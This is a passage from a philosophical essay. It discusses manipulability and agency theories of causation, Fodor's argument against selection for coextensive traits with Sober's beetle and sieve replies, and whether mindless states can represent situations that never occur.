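He argues that the circle is harmless, because checking whether something is an intervention on X does not require knowing whether X causes Y. The doctor can draw lots to decide who gets the drug, which deals with the third condition, and give the other patients sugar pills so that both groups experience being treated. She can do all this without already knowing whether the drug works; otherwise she could never find out by experiment.

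Woodward's account also has consequences that conflict with other theories, so it is not an empty definition. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, the failure to water it is a cause of its death on Woodward's account, since watering would have kept it alive. It is not a cause on theories that require a cause to pass energy or something similar to its effect, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

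Strandin argues that Woodward's analysis is viciously circular as a definition of causation, and that repairing earlier manipulability theories would make them viciously circular too. But he thinks part of Woodward's theory survives as an account of intervention, which helps to explain how we learn about causes by manipulating things. "Cause" can then be an empirical notion that is meaningful without a definition. This seems a good conclusion, because Woodward's theory was always more convincing about experiments than about the meaning of "cause".

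The same circularity appears in a claim on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, that counterfactuals can only be explained using counterfactuals. Structural causal models support the claim, since the equations used to calculate Joe's imagined exam score already described causal relationships.

Lewis is the obvious opponent of the claim. He ranks possible worlds by how badly they break our laws of nature and how far they match our world in particular facts, and officially he describes neither in causal or counterfactual terms. If his account works, the claim is false, but his account may well fail because it has trouble with miracles.

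Even if true, the claim does not show that counterfactuals depend on minds. We may be unable to explain "before" and "after" without using other words about time, but that is no reason to think that one event came before another only because somebody thought so. Similarly, we may have to explain "cause", "intervention" and "would have" in terms of one another, but none of these terms is psychological. Someone who thinks they involve an agent has to argue that people can learn what these words mean only by acting.

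### Being an agent without thinking about agents

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, makes an argument close to this one. He wants to explain why creatures in our situation came to think and talk in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology, and he no longer tries to say what causation is. Circularity is not a problem for this project, because we may describe our ancestors' actions in causal language as long as they did not need that language in order to act. They had to be agents, but could be so without thinking of themselves that way.

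Woodward objected that Menzies and Price derived the concept of a cause from conscious experience, when much of what we learn about causes consists of practical skills. Price replies that they meant "experience" in the sense of "teaching experience" in a job advertisement, which requires having taught, not just having watched others teach.

Price also accepts that not every free act is an intervention. He borrows a story from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about John, who works in a tie shop and learns to correct his judgements of colour for unusual lighting. We begin by trusting our eyes and learn when not to. Price thinks we likewise begin by trusting what our actions seem to bring about, and then learn exceptions such as the barometer and the placebo.

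Woodward has suggested something similar as a hypothesis about human psychology. People may treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default, without having an explicit concept of an intervention. Someone who flips an unfamiliar wall switch and sees a light come on will usually be right to conclude that the switch controls the light. A baby whose leg is tied to a mobile with string will usually be right, too, if she concludes that her kicks move it. The two philosophers therefore disagree little about how the concept arises.

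They still disagree about whether nature alone determines what counts as an intervention. Price starts from what it takes to deliberate. Someone making a decision treats whatever she can settle by choosing as open, and everything else as fixed. She has to treat anything she could know before she chooses as fixed, because she cannot know how a matter turns out while she is still deciding it. We have memories and records of the past but not of the future, so we treat the past as fixed and look for the effects of our choices in the future.

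What we count as a cause or an effect depends partly on where we live. As far as anyone knows, there may be regions of the universe where disorder increases toward what we call the past. Intelligent creatures there would presumably remember our future, make plans about our past, and take for causes what we take for effects. Price says that neither they nor we would be wrong. He compares the two groups to people on either side of a border who call each other foreigners. Foreigners are real, but who they are depends on who is speaking.

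Woodward himself gives a more ordinary example. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. He would have lived if a stranger in a distant city had brought him some, but nobody says that the stranger caused his death by staying at home. Woodward allows that such judgements depend partly on which possibilities we take seriously. Price sees this as a familiar case of two speakers differing in what they treat as open and what they treat as fixed.

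Price also argues that the objection about earthquakes applies to Woodward too. Woodward says that there are causes inside the sun, though nobody will ever intervene there. Price argues that an agency theorist can use whatever principle allows Woodward to extend causal claims from the laboratory to the sun. This answers the complaint that agency theories cannot cover remote events, but it does not show that the principle has anything to do with agents. It apparently has nothing to do with them if it consists of physical symmetries, such as the fact that moving an experiment from one place to another makes no difference.

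### Three kinds of dependence

In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) grants that creatures with a reversed sense of time are possible and asks what they would show. She distinguishes three ways a concept can depend on the people who use it.

A claim can depend on us in three ways. In the first, facts about us explain why we care about something, but what we say about it is not about us. In the second, the claim is true or false only relative to some feature of the speaker or the situation that the sentence leaves unstated. The third is like the second, except that the sentence contains a word, such as "here", that visibly takes its meaning from the situation. Price's comparison of causes with foreigners suggests that the meaning of "cause" shifts with the speaker, but Ismael argues that "cause" depends on us only in the first way.

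Her argument uses Hilary Putnam's story about a planet where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. Most people who hear it conclude that the inhabitants use the word "water" for something that is not water. Similarly, a relation may play the role in the reversed creatures' planning that causation plays in ours without being causation.

When Ismael tried the example on her students and on friends outside philosophy, most of those with no prior theory of causation had no strong intuition, and the rest disagreed. An informal poll cannot settle much, and she concludes only that people can use the word "cause" competently without knowing of any shift in its application, whereas everyone who can use "foreigner" knows that its application changes when they cross a border. Competent users of "cause" would be baffled by a headline announcing creatures for whom effects come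 before causes.

So Ismael sides with Price on where the concept comes from and with Woodward on what makes causal claims true. This fits the evidence better than either position alone. She also agrees with Price on an important point, that the direction from cause to effect is not a fundamental feature of the world. She cites Pearl, who says that the direction comes from our choice of which variables to treat as coming from outside the model. We usually choose earlier ones, because we want to know how our actions will turn out.

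This "choice" need not involve a mind. The law relating a resistor's voltage to its current doesn't specify which determines the other. In the two circuits with the 1,000-ohm resistor, the power supply fixed which of the two was set from outside, even if nobody looked at the circuit.

But we could include the supply in the model, and then whatever controls the supply, and so on. Pearl says that if we include the whole universe, nothing remains outside the model to intervene, so interventions disappear, and causality disappears with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is controversial, because we can still imagine the universe in a different state and use the laws to work out what would follow. If Pearl is right, an intervention requires something outside the model, but it doesn't have to be a person.

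Popa (2016) defends the agency theory in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* by arguing that all agents share the same basic structure of deliberation. If so, the truth of causal claims would not depend on each agent's abilities or wishes. Price's reversed creatures are a difficulty for this argument, because they deliberate exactly as we do but disagree with us about the direction of causation.

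Popa also argues that Woodward's account still depends on agents, because it defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables, which someone has to choose. In the earlier circuit of switch, relay and lamp, the switch is a direct cause of the lamp's being lit if we leave the relay out of our variables, but not if we include it. This dependence on us is real but shallow, because turning off the switch puts out the lamp whichever variables we list.

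### Experiments and the people who plan them

Buzzoni thinks Woodward was wrong to separate causes from human action. To experiment, a scientist has to vary one thing deliberately and see what else changes. This takes a plan and a free action that sets the apparatus going. Buzzoni argues that without such actions we could not identify any causal relations in nature.

Buzzoni says that "cause" has two sides, a concept that we make and a process that exists independently of us. A camper who cannot light a fire blames the damp match rather than the chemistry of the match head, because he could have kept the match dry but could not have changed its chemistry. The camper's interests explain which condition he calls the cause, but they do not change how damp affects burning. Buzzoni therefore objects to Price's claim that neither we nor creatures in a different situation would be objectively right.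 If both perspectives are on one reality, he thinks, it must be possible in principle to reconcile them.

Astronomy is the hard case for Buzzoni, since nobody experiments on galaxies. He replies that using a model of a galaxy differs only in degree from ordinary experimenting, because every experimenter must extend results from the laboratory to the world outside. He adds that astronomers intervene on the light they receive, for example by splitting it with a spectroscope. The first reply has some force, but the second doesn't help much, because splitting starlight changes only the light, and the relevant variable is the star.

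In any case, his argument concerns how we find causes out, and an intervention can occur without anyone finding out anything from it.

Buzzoni also suggests that only human beings can conceive of an action as possible without carrying it out. The possibility of running, he says, matters to a cat only when it runs. He concedes that nobody can be certain of this, and the claim needs much better evidence than this example. If it were true, it would limit which animals could think about interventions, but it would not affect the definition of an intervention.

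### A tree that thinks

Menzies and Price took from the philosopher Michael Dummett the idea of intelligent trees, which can think but cannot act. They hold that such beings would lack the concept of a cause, and Price repeats this view in a later paper. The example is a useful test because the trees have minds but are not agents.

Suppose one of these trees can see the barometer and the sky, and learns from the records that storms follow a low needle 80 per cent of the time. It can't work out from this alone whether the needle causes the storms. But if somebody gives it a structural causal model in which air pressure both moves the needle and causes storms, the tree can cut the needle off from the pressure in the model, set it to "low" and calculate that the chance of a storm is still 20 per cent. The barometer's owner got the same answer by moving the needle with her hand, but the tree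 can do the calculation without ever having moved anything.

The tree could sometimes do without the gift. If a worn spring makes the needle stick at "low" at times unrelated to the weather, the tree can see that storms are no more common on those days. But it needs some reason to think that the sticking is unrelated to the air pressure. The barometer's owner can decide when to move the needle, and she can usually assume that her movements do not depend on the weather. Because she is an agent, she can regularly make changes that are probably interventions, while the tree has to wait for one to happen by accident and recognise it.

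Although the tree cannot act, it can use the difference between a needle that brings storms and one that merely accompanies them to predict storms. On a morning when it can see that the spring has stuck, a tree that relied on the records alone would expect a storm with a probability of 80 per cent. One that understood the needle would put the probability at 20 per cent, and over many such mornings its forecasts would be better. This answers a reply Price could make, that the tree has only numbers and, since it cannot act, no use for the difference.

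## Can selection without a mind favour one trait over another that always accompanies it?

The tree had to distinguish a needle that brings storms from one that merely accompanies them. Biologists face a similar task when two traits always occur together, such as a heart's pumping of blood and its thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, discusses an imaginary population in which some organisms have hearts that pump and thump, and the rest have no hearts. Some generations later, every organism has a heart. Thumping has spread as far as pumping, but it seems obvious that only pumping helped the organisms survive.

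Two traits are coextensive when exactly the same individuals have them. Pumping and thumping are coextensive in this population, though they need not be in others. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, says there was selection *of* both traits but selection *for* only one. Selection of a trait means the process ends up keeping individuals that have it. On Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully.

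Biologists routinely distinguish the trait that selection favours from traits that merely accompany it. A useless or harmful trait can spread because the gene that causes it also has a useful effect. Genes close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a harmful gene can also spread by "hitchhiking" with a useful neighbour.

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism* (2008), denied that natural selection can favour one of two traits that always occur together over the other. He repeated the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Both men were atheists and accepted that species evolve from common ancestors, but they objected to natural selection as the explanation of how species come to have their traits.

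### Frogs, flies and black dots

Fodor's argument starts from a point about language. Someone may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. Philosophers say that "believes that" creates an intensional context, in which replacing a term with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. "Selects" does not create such a context, because a process that selected the animals with pumping hearts also selected the animals with thumping hearts, which are the same animals. "Selects for" does create one, since there can be selection for pumping without selection for thumping.

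Intensional language is not in itself a sign of a mind. The word "intensional" is easy to confuse with "intentional", which philosophers apply to states that are about something, such as beliefs. Reports of beliefs are the standard examples of intensional contexts, but Fodor himself notes that statements about laws of nature are intensional too. Suppose that the metal objects in a kitchen happen to be exactly the objects that somebody's grandmother left her. It may be a law that metal objects conduct electricity, but it is not a law that inherited ones do.

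Fodor's main example is a frog that catches flies. Around an ordinary pond, nearly all the small black dots in the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots eats just as well as one that snaps at flies. Philosophers call the question of what the frog is snapping at the disjunction problem, because the possible answers include disjunctions such as "a fly or a pellet".

A popular answer from teleosemantics is that the frog's snap is aimed at flies because evolution selected it for catching them. Fodor objects that this is circular, because "selected for" already distinguishes flies from the black dots that coincide with them, and the theory was supposed to explain how anything in a frog could make that distinction.

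The difference between flies and black dots shows up in counterfactuals. Fodor imagines surroundings in which the black dots are mostly airgun pellets. Frogs that snapped only at flies would do well there, while frogs that snapped at anything black would mostly swallow pellets. So if evolution selected frogs for catching flies, something must be true about surroundings that no frog has ever lived in, and Fodor asks what could make it true.

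### Granny and Mother Nature

Sober sets out the argument of the book in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows. T and T* are two coextensive traits.

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain counterfactuals are true, such as that T would spread and T* would not if the two came apart.
2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
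3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there is never selection for T but not for T*. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, and Sober accepts the first and third.

Fodor uses the example of Granny, who grows zinnias to sell at market, to explain how an agent could make the counterfactuals true. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, though Granny may not know or care about this. She selects for market value, not roots, because she wants the money. If the best-selling zinnias had short roots, she would choose those. According to Fodor, she selects for "whatever it is that she has in mind when she does her selecting".

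Fodor adds in a note that Granny could be a robot with no conscious states, and the logic would be the same as long as she selected "with an end in view". His argument therefore requires a goal but not consciousness, and he doesn't explain how a robot comes to have a goal. If having a goal is only a matter of how the robot's choices would change if roots and prices were no longer correlated, many simple devices may have goals. If it requires an internal state that represents money, we need to know what makes that state represent money and not roots, which is the same problem that arises with the frog.

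Natural selection has no goal. Popular writers on evolution often describe Mother Nature as preferring one design to another, or genes as wanting to copy themselves. Fodor replies that Mother Nature does not exist and so cannot cause anything.

The remaining possibility is a law that animals with T beat animals without it, which would cover contests that never take place as well as those that do. But Fodor doubts that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal to hide if its surroundings are green, though it may also hide the animal from potential mates. Fodor thinks it doesn't help to add that the law holds only when other things are equal, as many scientific laws do. A great many big animals and a great many small ones are successful, and neither size is generally better, even allowing for exceptions.

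Fodor compares evolutionary success with getting rich. There is always some explanation of how a particular person got rich, but Andrew Carnegie's heirs and Genghis Khan got rich in such different ways that there is unlikely to be a theory of getting rich in general. He concludes that good evolutionary explanations are historical narratives, like the claim that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge. Such narratives may well be true, but in his view they do not support counterfactuals.

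### What holds up the sieve

In 1984, Sober described a toy that seems to favour one of two traits that always occur together, without a mind. It contains large red balls, medium-sized yellow balls and small green balls. Inside are several discs with holes, which get smaller from each disc to the one below. When somebody shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top. This separates the balls by both colour and size, but the toy selects for size, because a small red ball would have reached the bottom and a large green one would not.

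In another note, Fodor discusses a similar device, a filter with round holes that lets round red pebbles through and stops square ones of other colours. A round green pebble would have got through as well. Fodor accepts this counterfactual and says that "the structure of the mechanism" grounds it. He considers explaining it by a very local law about this kind of machine, but finds that forced and unnecessary.

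This concession seriously weakens the second premise, because the structure of a filter is neither an intention nor a law of selection. If that structure can make counterfactuals true, then intentions and laws of selection are not the only things that can, and Fodor must explain why the structure of a predator's eye could not do the same.

His reason is that competition is central to natural selection but plays no part in the filter, which would treat a pebble the same way even if it were the only one. But competition mainly affects how common a trait becomes. The colour of a mouse's coat can affect whether a hawk spots it even if there is no other mouse in the field. Sometimes a trait helps an animal only because of what its rivals are like, but in those cases the rivals are part of the mechanism.

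Sober also answers two objections from the book. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that we understand the toy because we know its internal structure, whereas natural selection is supposed to work through an animal's relation to its surroundings. Sober replies that the toy also works through a relation, between the size of the balls and the size of the holes. Their second objection is that what a sieve selects for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest pieces and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that users decide which balls count as winners, but the toy sorts by size and not by colour whichever they choose. In natural selection nobody has to choose, because the winners are the organisms that survive and reproduce.

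### Painted beetles

Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten* (2010), suggests starting with a single death. A predator sees a poorly camouflaged animal and eats it. The process of growth that produced the animal's outer colour also gave some internal part a distinctive colour. The outer colour led to the animal's death, because that is the colour the predator saw. If this can be true of one animal, Godfrey-Smith argues, it can be true of a thousand. If the outer colour is also inherited, the result is natural selection for one colour and not the other.

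Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 1,000 beetles live on dark bark. Half of them have dark shells and dark gut linings, and the other half have pale shells and pale gut linings. Over a season, 60 per cent of the dark beetles survive and 40 per cent of the pale ones, which leaves 300 dark beetles and 200 pale. If the survivors breed equally well and their offspring inherit both colours, 60 per cent of the next generation will have dark shells. After another season like the first, the figure will be

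(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.52,

or about 69 per cent. The figures for dark gut linings are exactly the same, so these records cannot tell us which colour matters.

An experimenter now repaints some of the shells. She also finds a dye that changes the gut lining and nothing else. The percentages of beetles that survive are:

| | Dark lining | Pale lining |
|---|---|---|
| Dark shell | 60 | 60 |
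| Pale shell | 40 | 40 |

In nature, a beetle's shell and lining always match, so the experimenter made the two mismatched combinations. Changing the shell alone changes survival by 20 percentage points, and changing the lining alone has no effect. There was therefore selection for dark shells, which affect survival, but only selection of dark linings, which accompany them.

The experimenter also needs a control, like the doctor's sugar pills, so she paints some dark shells dark and some pale shells pale to check whether the paint itself keeps birds away.

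Birds were hunting by sight before she arrived, and the unpainted dark beetles were already surviving because of their shells, so her experiment revealed this selection but did not cause it. If the linings had mattered instead, perhaps because the dark pigment protected the gut from a poison, the records from the wild could have been identical, but the experiment would have had the opposite result.

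Sober describes how researchers can do something similar with genes. If two genes always occur together in a natural population, researchers can disable ("knock out") one gene in one group of laboratory organisms, the other in a second group, and both in a third. By comparing how well the groups survive and reproduce, they can learn which gene contributes to success. Knocking out both genes can also reveal that each compensates for the loss of the other. These experiments provide evidence of selection for a gene, but a gene that makes no difference in a warm laboratory with plenty of food may matter a great deal in the wild.

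Experiments can separate some traits more easily than others. Fodor asked whether evolution selected polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Blackburn (2007), in a letter headed *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, replied that we should look at other animals. Bears elsewhere are not white, and mountain hares change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps all of these animals, but being white helps only where it provides camouflage. In another letter under the same heading, the philosopher Tim Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green. If they did just as well, that would suggest that selection favoured warm fur and that whiteness was merely linked to warmth. Green dye removes both whiteness and the match with the snow, so it could not separate the two, but Lewens did not think this mattered. Polar bears match the snow by being white, so their whiteness produces their camouflage,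 whereas the beetles' gut linings merely accompany theirs.

It is harder to tell which trait mattered when the events are in the distant past. Fodor asks whether small mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because they were small. They might have done so even without a meteor, by eating dinosaur eggs. Or they might have needed the meteor, because their tolerance of a changing climate saved them. Nobody can rerun these events to check, and a good storyteller can defend either answer. This is a fair warning against confident stories about what ancient traits were for, but our not knowing which trait helped the mammals does not show that no trait did.

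### Were Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini misread?

Many critics took the book to deny that, when two traits always occur together, one can cause an animal's success while the other does not. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made this charge in *Misunderstanding Darwin* (2010), and also complained that the book showed "no detailed engagement with the practice of evolutionary biology". Cobb (2010), in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"*, described Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's angry letter about a review by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Cobb remarked that most of us conclude we expressed a point badly when a reader misses it.

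In *What Darwin Got Wrong: Update for the paperback edition*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reject as preposterous the view that Block and Kitcher attributed to them, that there is no fact about which of two coextensive traits (traits that always occur together) causes success. They agree that scientists can often discover which trait is the cause. If Scotch on the rocks makes you tipsy, you can find out whether the ice is to blame by drinking whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. They claim that natural selection cannot separate the traits in this way, because it can't run experiments, look inside an organism or form a theory. They say it responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and coextensive traits are equally well correlated with fitness.

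The book was partly responsible for the critics' misreading. Sober quotes a passage where it states that one "might equally say" that his toy sorts for colour, although a page earlier it states that the toy's effect on the balls is independent of their colour.

The clarified claim is not much better. It assumes that natural selection must infer which trait is responsible from survival records alone, as a statistician might. But in the beetle example, nothing has to recognise a correlation. A bird sees a pale shell against dark bark and eats the beetle. The gut lining is correlated with survival, but it has no effect on the bird. Godfrey-Smith makes much the same point. He says that once one trait helps animals to reproduce and the other does not, there is nothing further for selection to achieve or fail to do. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini rightly complain about writers who treat selection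 as an agent, but he thinks they come close to doing so themselves.

They reply that if "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then we cannot explain why a trait causes success by saying that it was selected for, just as we cannot explain why John is an unmarried man by saying that he is a bachelor. This is correct, but the theory does not need that explanation. Birds' eyesight explains why dark shells help beetles to survive. Natural selection explains why dark shells are more common two seasons later. These are different facts, because dark shells could have saved just as many beetles without becoming more common if young beetles did not inherit their parents' colour.

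### Doing without laws

Sober also attacks the fourth premise. He points out that there is a law of gravity even though the gravitational pull on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, however many objects there are, whereas a general law of fitness would have to take account of every kind of creature and every kind of environment. Their argument is stronger, at least if the law is supposed to specify which traits help animals in general.

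But evolutionary theory contains more modest generalisations, and Sober's example is a model of sex ratios that R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Suppose the next generation of some species will contain 60 males and 40 females, who mate at random and have 120 offspring. Since every offspring has one father and one mother, the males will average 2 offspring each and the females 3. A parent with five daughters can therefore expect 15 grandchildren, while one with five sons can expect only 10. If sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, selection favours producing daughters. If there were 40 males and 60 females instead, selection would favour producing sons.

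Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that such models only work out the consequences of idealised assumptions and do not reveal causes. Sober agrees that the models are mathematical truths when carefully stated, but he thinks this leaves his opponents with a dilemma, because the models support counterfactuals. If we call the models laws, the fourth premise is false. If we insist that a law must be an empirical discovery, then something other than a law can support counterfactuals, and the second premise is false. The second half of the dilemma is less secure, because even if a model is a mathematical truth, we still have to find out whether a real population meets its assumptions, such as random mating.

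Sober's point about Waterloo is simpler and more convincing. Fodor allows that the mud caused Napoleon's defeat even if there are no laws about mud and battles. In the same way, dark shells could cause beetles to survive even if there are no laws about dark shells. Some philosophers think every causal claim depends on a law of some kind, and Sober leaves this open. If they are right, the laws of optics and chemistry might be enough, and few people think those require a mind.

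The linguist Norbert Hornstein was more sympathetic to Fodor. In *Fodor and Piatelli Palmarini on Natural Selection* (2017), he reconstructs the argument in twelve steps and finds it "pretty powerful if correct", though he says he aims to explain it, not defend it. In his version, biologists can and do give causal explanations of particular cases, but these have nothing in common except that some creatures win and others lose. Discoveries about how bodies develop might supply a general mechanism, but then the explanation would come from those discoveries, not from natural selection. Crediting natural selection would be like saying that Newton's theory explains electromagnetism because we can add Maxwell's equations to it.

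This position is easier to defend, but it is about whether natural selection counts as a general theory. In Hornstein's version, biologists can still explain particular cases causally. If one of those explanations is that dark shells hid beetles from birds, then selection without a mind has favoured one trait over another that always accompanies it.

### Back to the frog

Sober's definition gives a less clear result for the frog than for the heart. The heart's thumping does nothing for an animal, but both of the coextensive properties of the frog's prey matter. Being a black dot triggers the snap, and being a fly makes the catch nourishing. If we replaced the flies with pellets, the frog would snap and go hungry, and if we made the flies invisible to it, it would go hungry without snapping. These facts don't settle whether the frog's internal state is about flies, black dots or food.

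Fodor assumed that thoughts have definite contents, concluded that natural selection could not provide them, and rejected Darwin's theory. A philosopher who thinks that content must come from natural selection could agree that selection cannot provide definite contents, but keep Darwin's theory and deny that thoughts have such contents. On this view, no fact settles whether the frog's state is about flies or about flies-or-pellets, and human thoughts are also less definite than the sentences we use to report them.

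This is easier to believe about frogs than about people. A woman who takes an umbrella because of the forecast seems to be thinking about rain, not about rain-or-lawn-sprinklers. In any case, the frog problem is about content, so it gives us no reason to doubt that hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping.

Saying that natural selection only removes traits and never favours any does not avoid Fodor's question. This view has the advantage of leaving room for neutral traits, which survive only because nothing removes them. But pale shells and pale gut linings disappear together, so we can still ask which of them selection acted against. The answer is again the shells, because birds can see them and cannot see the gut linings.

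### The breeder and the foxes

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that human breeders differ from natural selection because we can ask breeders what they selected for. They point out that breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with curly tails, floppy ears and patchy coats. The best-known example is the foxes that scientists bred for tameness. The scientists wanted tame foxes, so it seems they selected for tameness and not for the curly tails that came with it.

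Lewens noticed that Fodor gave a different reason when he wrote about tameness and curly tails. Fodor said that curly tails do not enhance fitness and just happen to be linked to tameness. This is a causal test, and it works equally well without a breeder.

The trait a breeder's choices favour can differ from the one she intends to favour. She might sincerely intend to breed only from tame foxes, but judge each fox as she walks up to its cage and, without realising it, find floppy ears friendly. As long as all the tame foxes have floppy ears and all the others have upright ones, she chooses tame foxes every time. If some foxes are then born with only one of the two traits, she might keep 8 out of 10 nervous foxes with floppy ears, but only 1 out of 10 tame foxes with upright ears.

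If asked, the breeder will truthfully say that she has tameness in mind, so on Fodor's account she selects for tameness. But Fodor also says that Granny's interest in money decides what she would do if prices and roots no longer went together. This breeder's interest in tameness does not decide what she does when tameness and floppy ears no longer go together, because she keeps the floppy-eared foxes instead of the tame ones. If selection for a trait depends on counterfactuals, as the first premise says, she has been selecting for floppy ears.

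The breeder was trying to select for tameness and failed. Natural selection has no aims, so it can't fail in this way. The breeder can also find out that the ears misled her, and ask a colleague to test the foxes in some other way. Her intention therefore adds a standard by which her choices can be mistaken, but it doesn't change the fact that those choices depended on the ears all along.

*On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (Harnad, 2009) quotes Darwin on "unconscious" selection, which happens when people breed from their best animals without meaning to create a new breed. Harnad suggests that psychologists could use experiments to test whether breeders would choose a trait as strongly if it no longer came with another. So a breeder's own account is evidence, though sometimes weak, of what she selects for. Harnad also treats breeding as a special case of natural selection, in which the animals'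 environment happens to include people with preferences.

Granny's case is simpler because her intention controls her choices. She wants money, so she would choose zinnias with short roots if those sold better, just as the holes in Sober's toy would let a small red ball reach the bottom.

### Beetles that no bird has met

Another argument in the book does not mention laws. Selection is a causal process, and actual causes are not sensitive to things that merely might have happened. But the difference between a trait that is selected for and one that accompanies it depends on what would have happened if one trait had occurred without the other. So selection cannot be sensitive to the difference. Sober replies that a causal claim can describe the actual world even if it has consequences for what would have happened. If a woman fell because she slipped on a banana skin, it may follow that she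 would not have fallen if she hadn't slipped, but the claim is about her actual fall.

The beetle example shows the flaw in the argument. The bird's eyes and the colour of the bark explain why it ate a pale beetle, and they also make it true that it would probably have missed the same beetle with a dark shell. This holds even though the bird has never met a painted beetle and is not responding to one.

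Fodor was therefore right that selection for a trait involves counterfactuals, but they only have to be true of the process. Nothing in the process has to represent them, just as a glass can be fragile without representing being dropped. Granny can also represent them, since she can wonder what she would pick if her customers wanted short roots. The experimenter also had to think about beetles with dark shells and pale linings before there were any, but the birds only had to look for food.

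## Can a state without a mind behind it be about a situation that never occurs?

No beetle had both a dark shell and a pale gut lining before the experimenter made one, so no such beetle could have caused her first thought about one. If she had then cancelled the experiment, the thought would still have been about a beetle of that kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an argument, perhaps best credited to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, that being about something cannot be a physical relation. If the sun shines on a garden, both must exist. But Billy can hope to meet a unicorn even though there are no unicorns.

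The simplest physical theory holds that a state is about whatever causes it. If somebody glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat, the theory implies that the state is about cats or crumpled paper, since the paper caused it, and so the person has made no mistake. The theory has even more trouble explaining how a woman who takes her umbrella can represent the wet walk she avoids, because that walk never happens and so causes nothing.

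We could try to explain thoughts about unreal things as combinations of thoughts about real ones. A unicorn is roughly a horse with a horn, and the wet walk combines walking, rain and having no umbrella, all of which the woman has experienced. Philosophers disagree about how far complex concepts can be built from simple ones, but counterfactuals are easier to explain this way than unicorns because they usually rearrange familiar things. We still need to explain why the parts of the thought are about walking and rain.

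A walk that never happens cannot act on neurons or transistors, so explaining how a state can be about that walk is no harder for machines than for brains. Unless minds can be about things in a way that nothing else can, this difficulty gives no reason to think that representing the walk requires a mind.

The usual candidate is original meaning, the meaning a state has by itself. As Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the word "cat" plausibly means cats because of what people take it to mean. Thoughts can't all get their meaning this way, because each would need a further thought to give it meaning, and so on without end. So if words get their meaning from people's thoughts, something must have original meaning. The question is whether that something has to be a mind.

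### The man in the room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. The man follows the rules and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker might have given, but he still understands no Chinese.

The rules could also be those of the chess program that considers a capture and rejects it. After hours of work, the man writes down a mark the programmers would read as minus 3, then passes out another they would read as a retreat. He has done everything the program does without knowing he is playing chess. Searle would say the minus 3 has only derived meaning, which it gets from the programmers.

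This conclusion rests on the premise that following rules for shuffling shapes cannot give the shapes meaning. Even if that is true, a symbol might get its meaning from its connections with things outside the room, or from the history that put it there. Searle considered the suggestion of connecting the program to a robot's cameras and motors, and replied that the man could process the camera signals too without knowing where they came from.

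That reply shows that the man does not understand the signals, but it does not show that the signals are about nothing. A state can be about something without anybody in the system understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's internal states can have content, and that this does not imply that the model understands language or has a mind. Searle himself thought that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines with the right causal powers. But he never specified those powers precisely enough for us to check whether anything other than a brain has them.

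### Experience as the source of meaning

Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel, and Angela Mendelovici have defended versions of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that original meaning comes from conscious experience. When the woman vividly imagines walking through cold rain, her experience seems to be of something without anyone having to interpret it. Horgan and Tienson imagined a brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences as an ordinary person like her. They conclude that the two share a basic kind of content, even though the brain has never been near rain.

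The theory easily accounts for situations that never occur, because imagining a walk does not require the walk to exist. But it treats the link between an experience and what the experience is about as basic, while rival theories try to explain it.

The claim that only conscious minds have original meaning also requires the premise that unconscious states never have it. This premise would be false if an unconscious state could be right or wrong without help from a conscious one. Shea gives the example of someone walking along a street, whose brain adjusts her steps to the path and the people around her while she thinks about something else. If an unconscious state guiding her steps places the kerb a few centimetres too far away, she stumbles. Kriegel answers that such states derive their content from how an ideal interpreter would make sense of them. It is hard to see what the interpreter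 adds, since the state was already guiding her foot, well or badly.

The theory also doesn't rule out original meaning in machines unless we add a claim about which things are conscious. A chess program with the right kind of experiences could have it too.

### Knowing that one could be wrong

Davidson argued, without appealing to experience, that there is no thought without language. In his example, a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson thought that to be surprised in this way, the man must notice that what he believed differs from how things are, so he must have the idea that a belief can be false. Davidson argued that a creature can get this idea only by communicating with others about a world they share.

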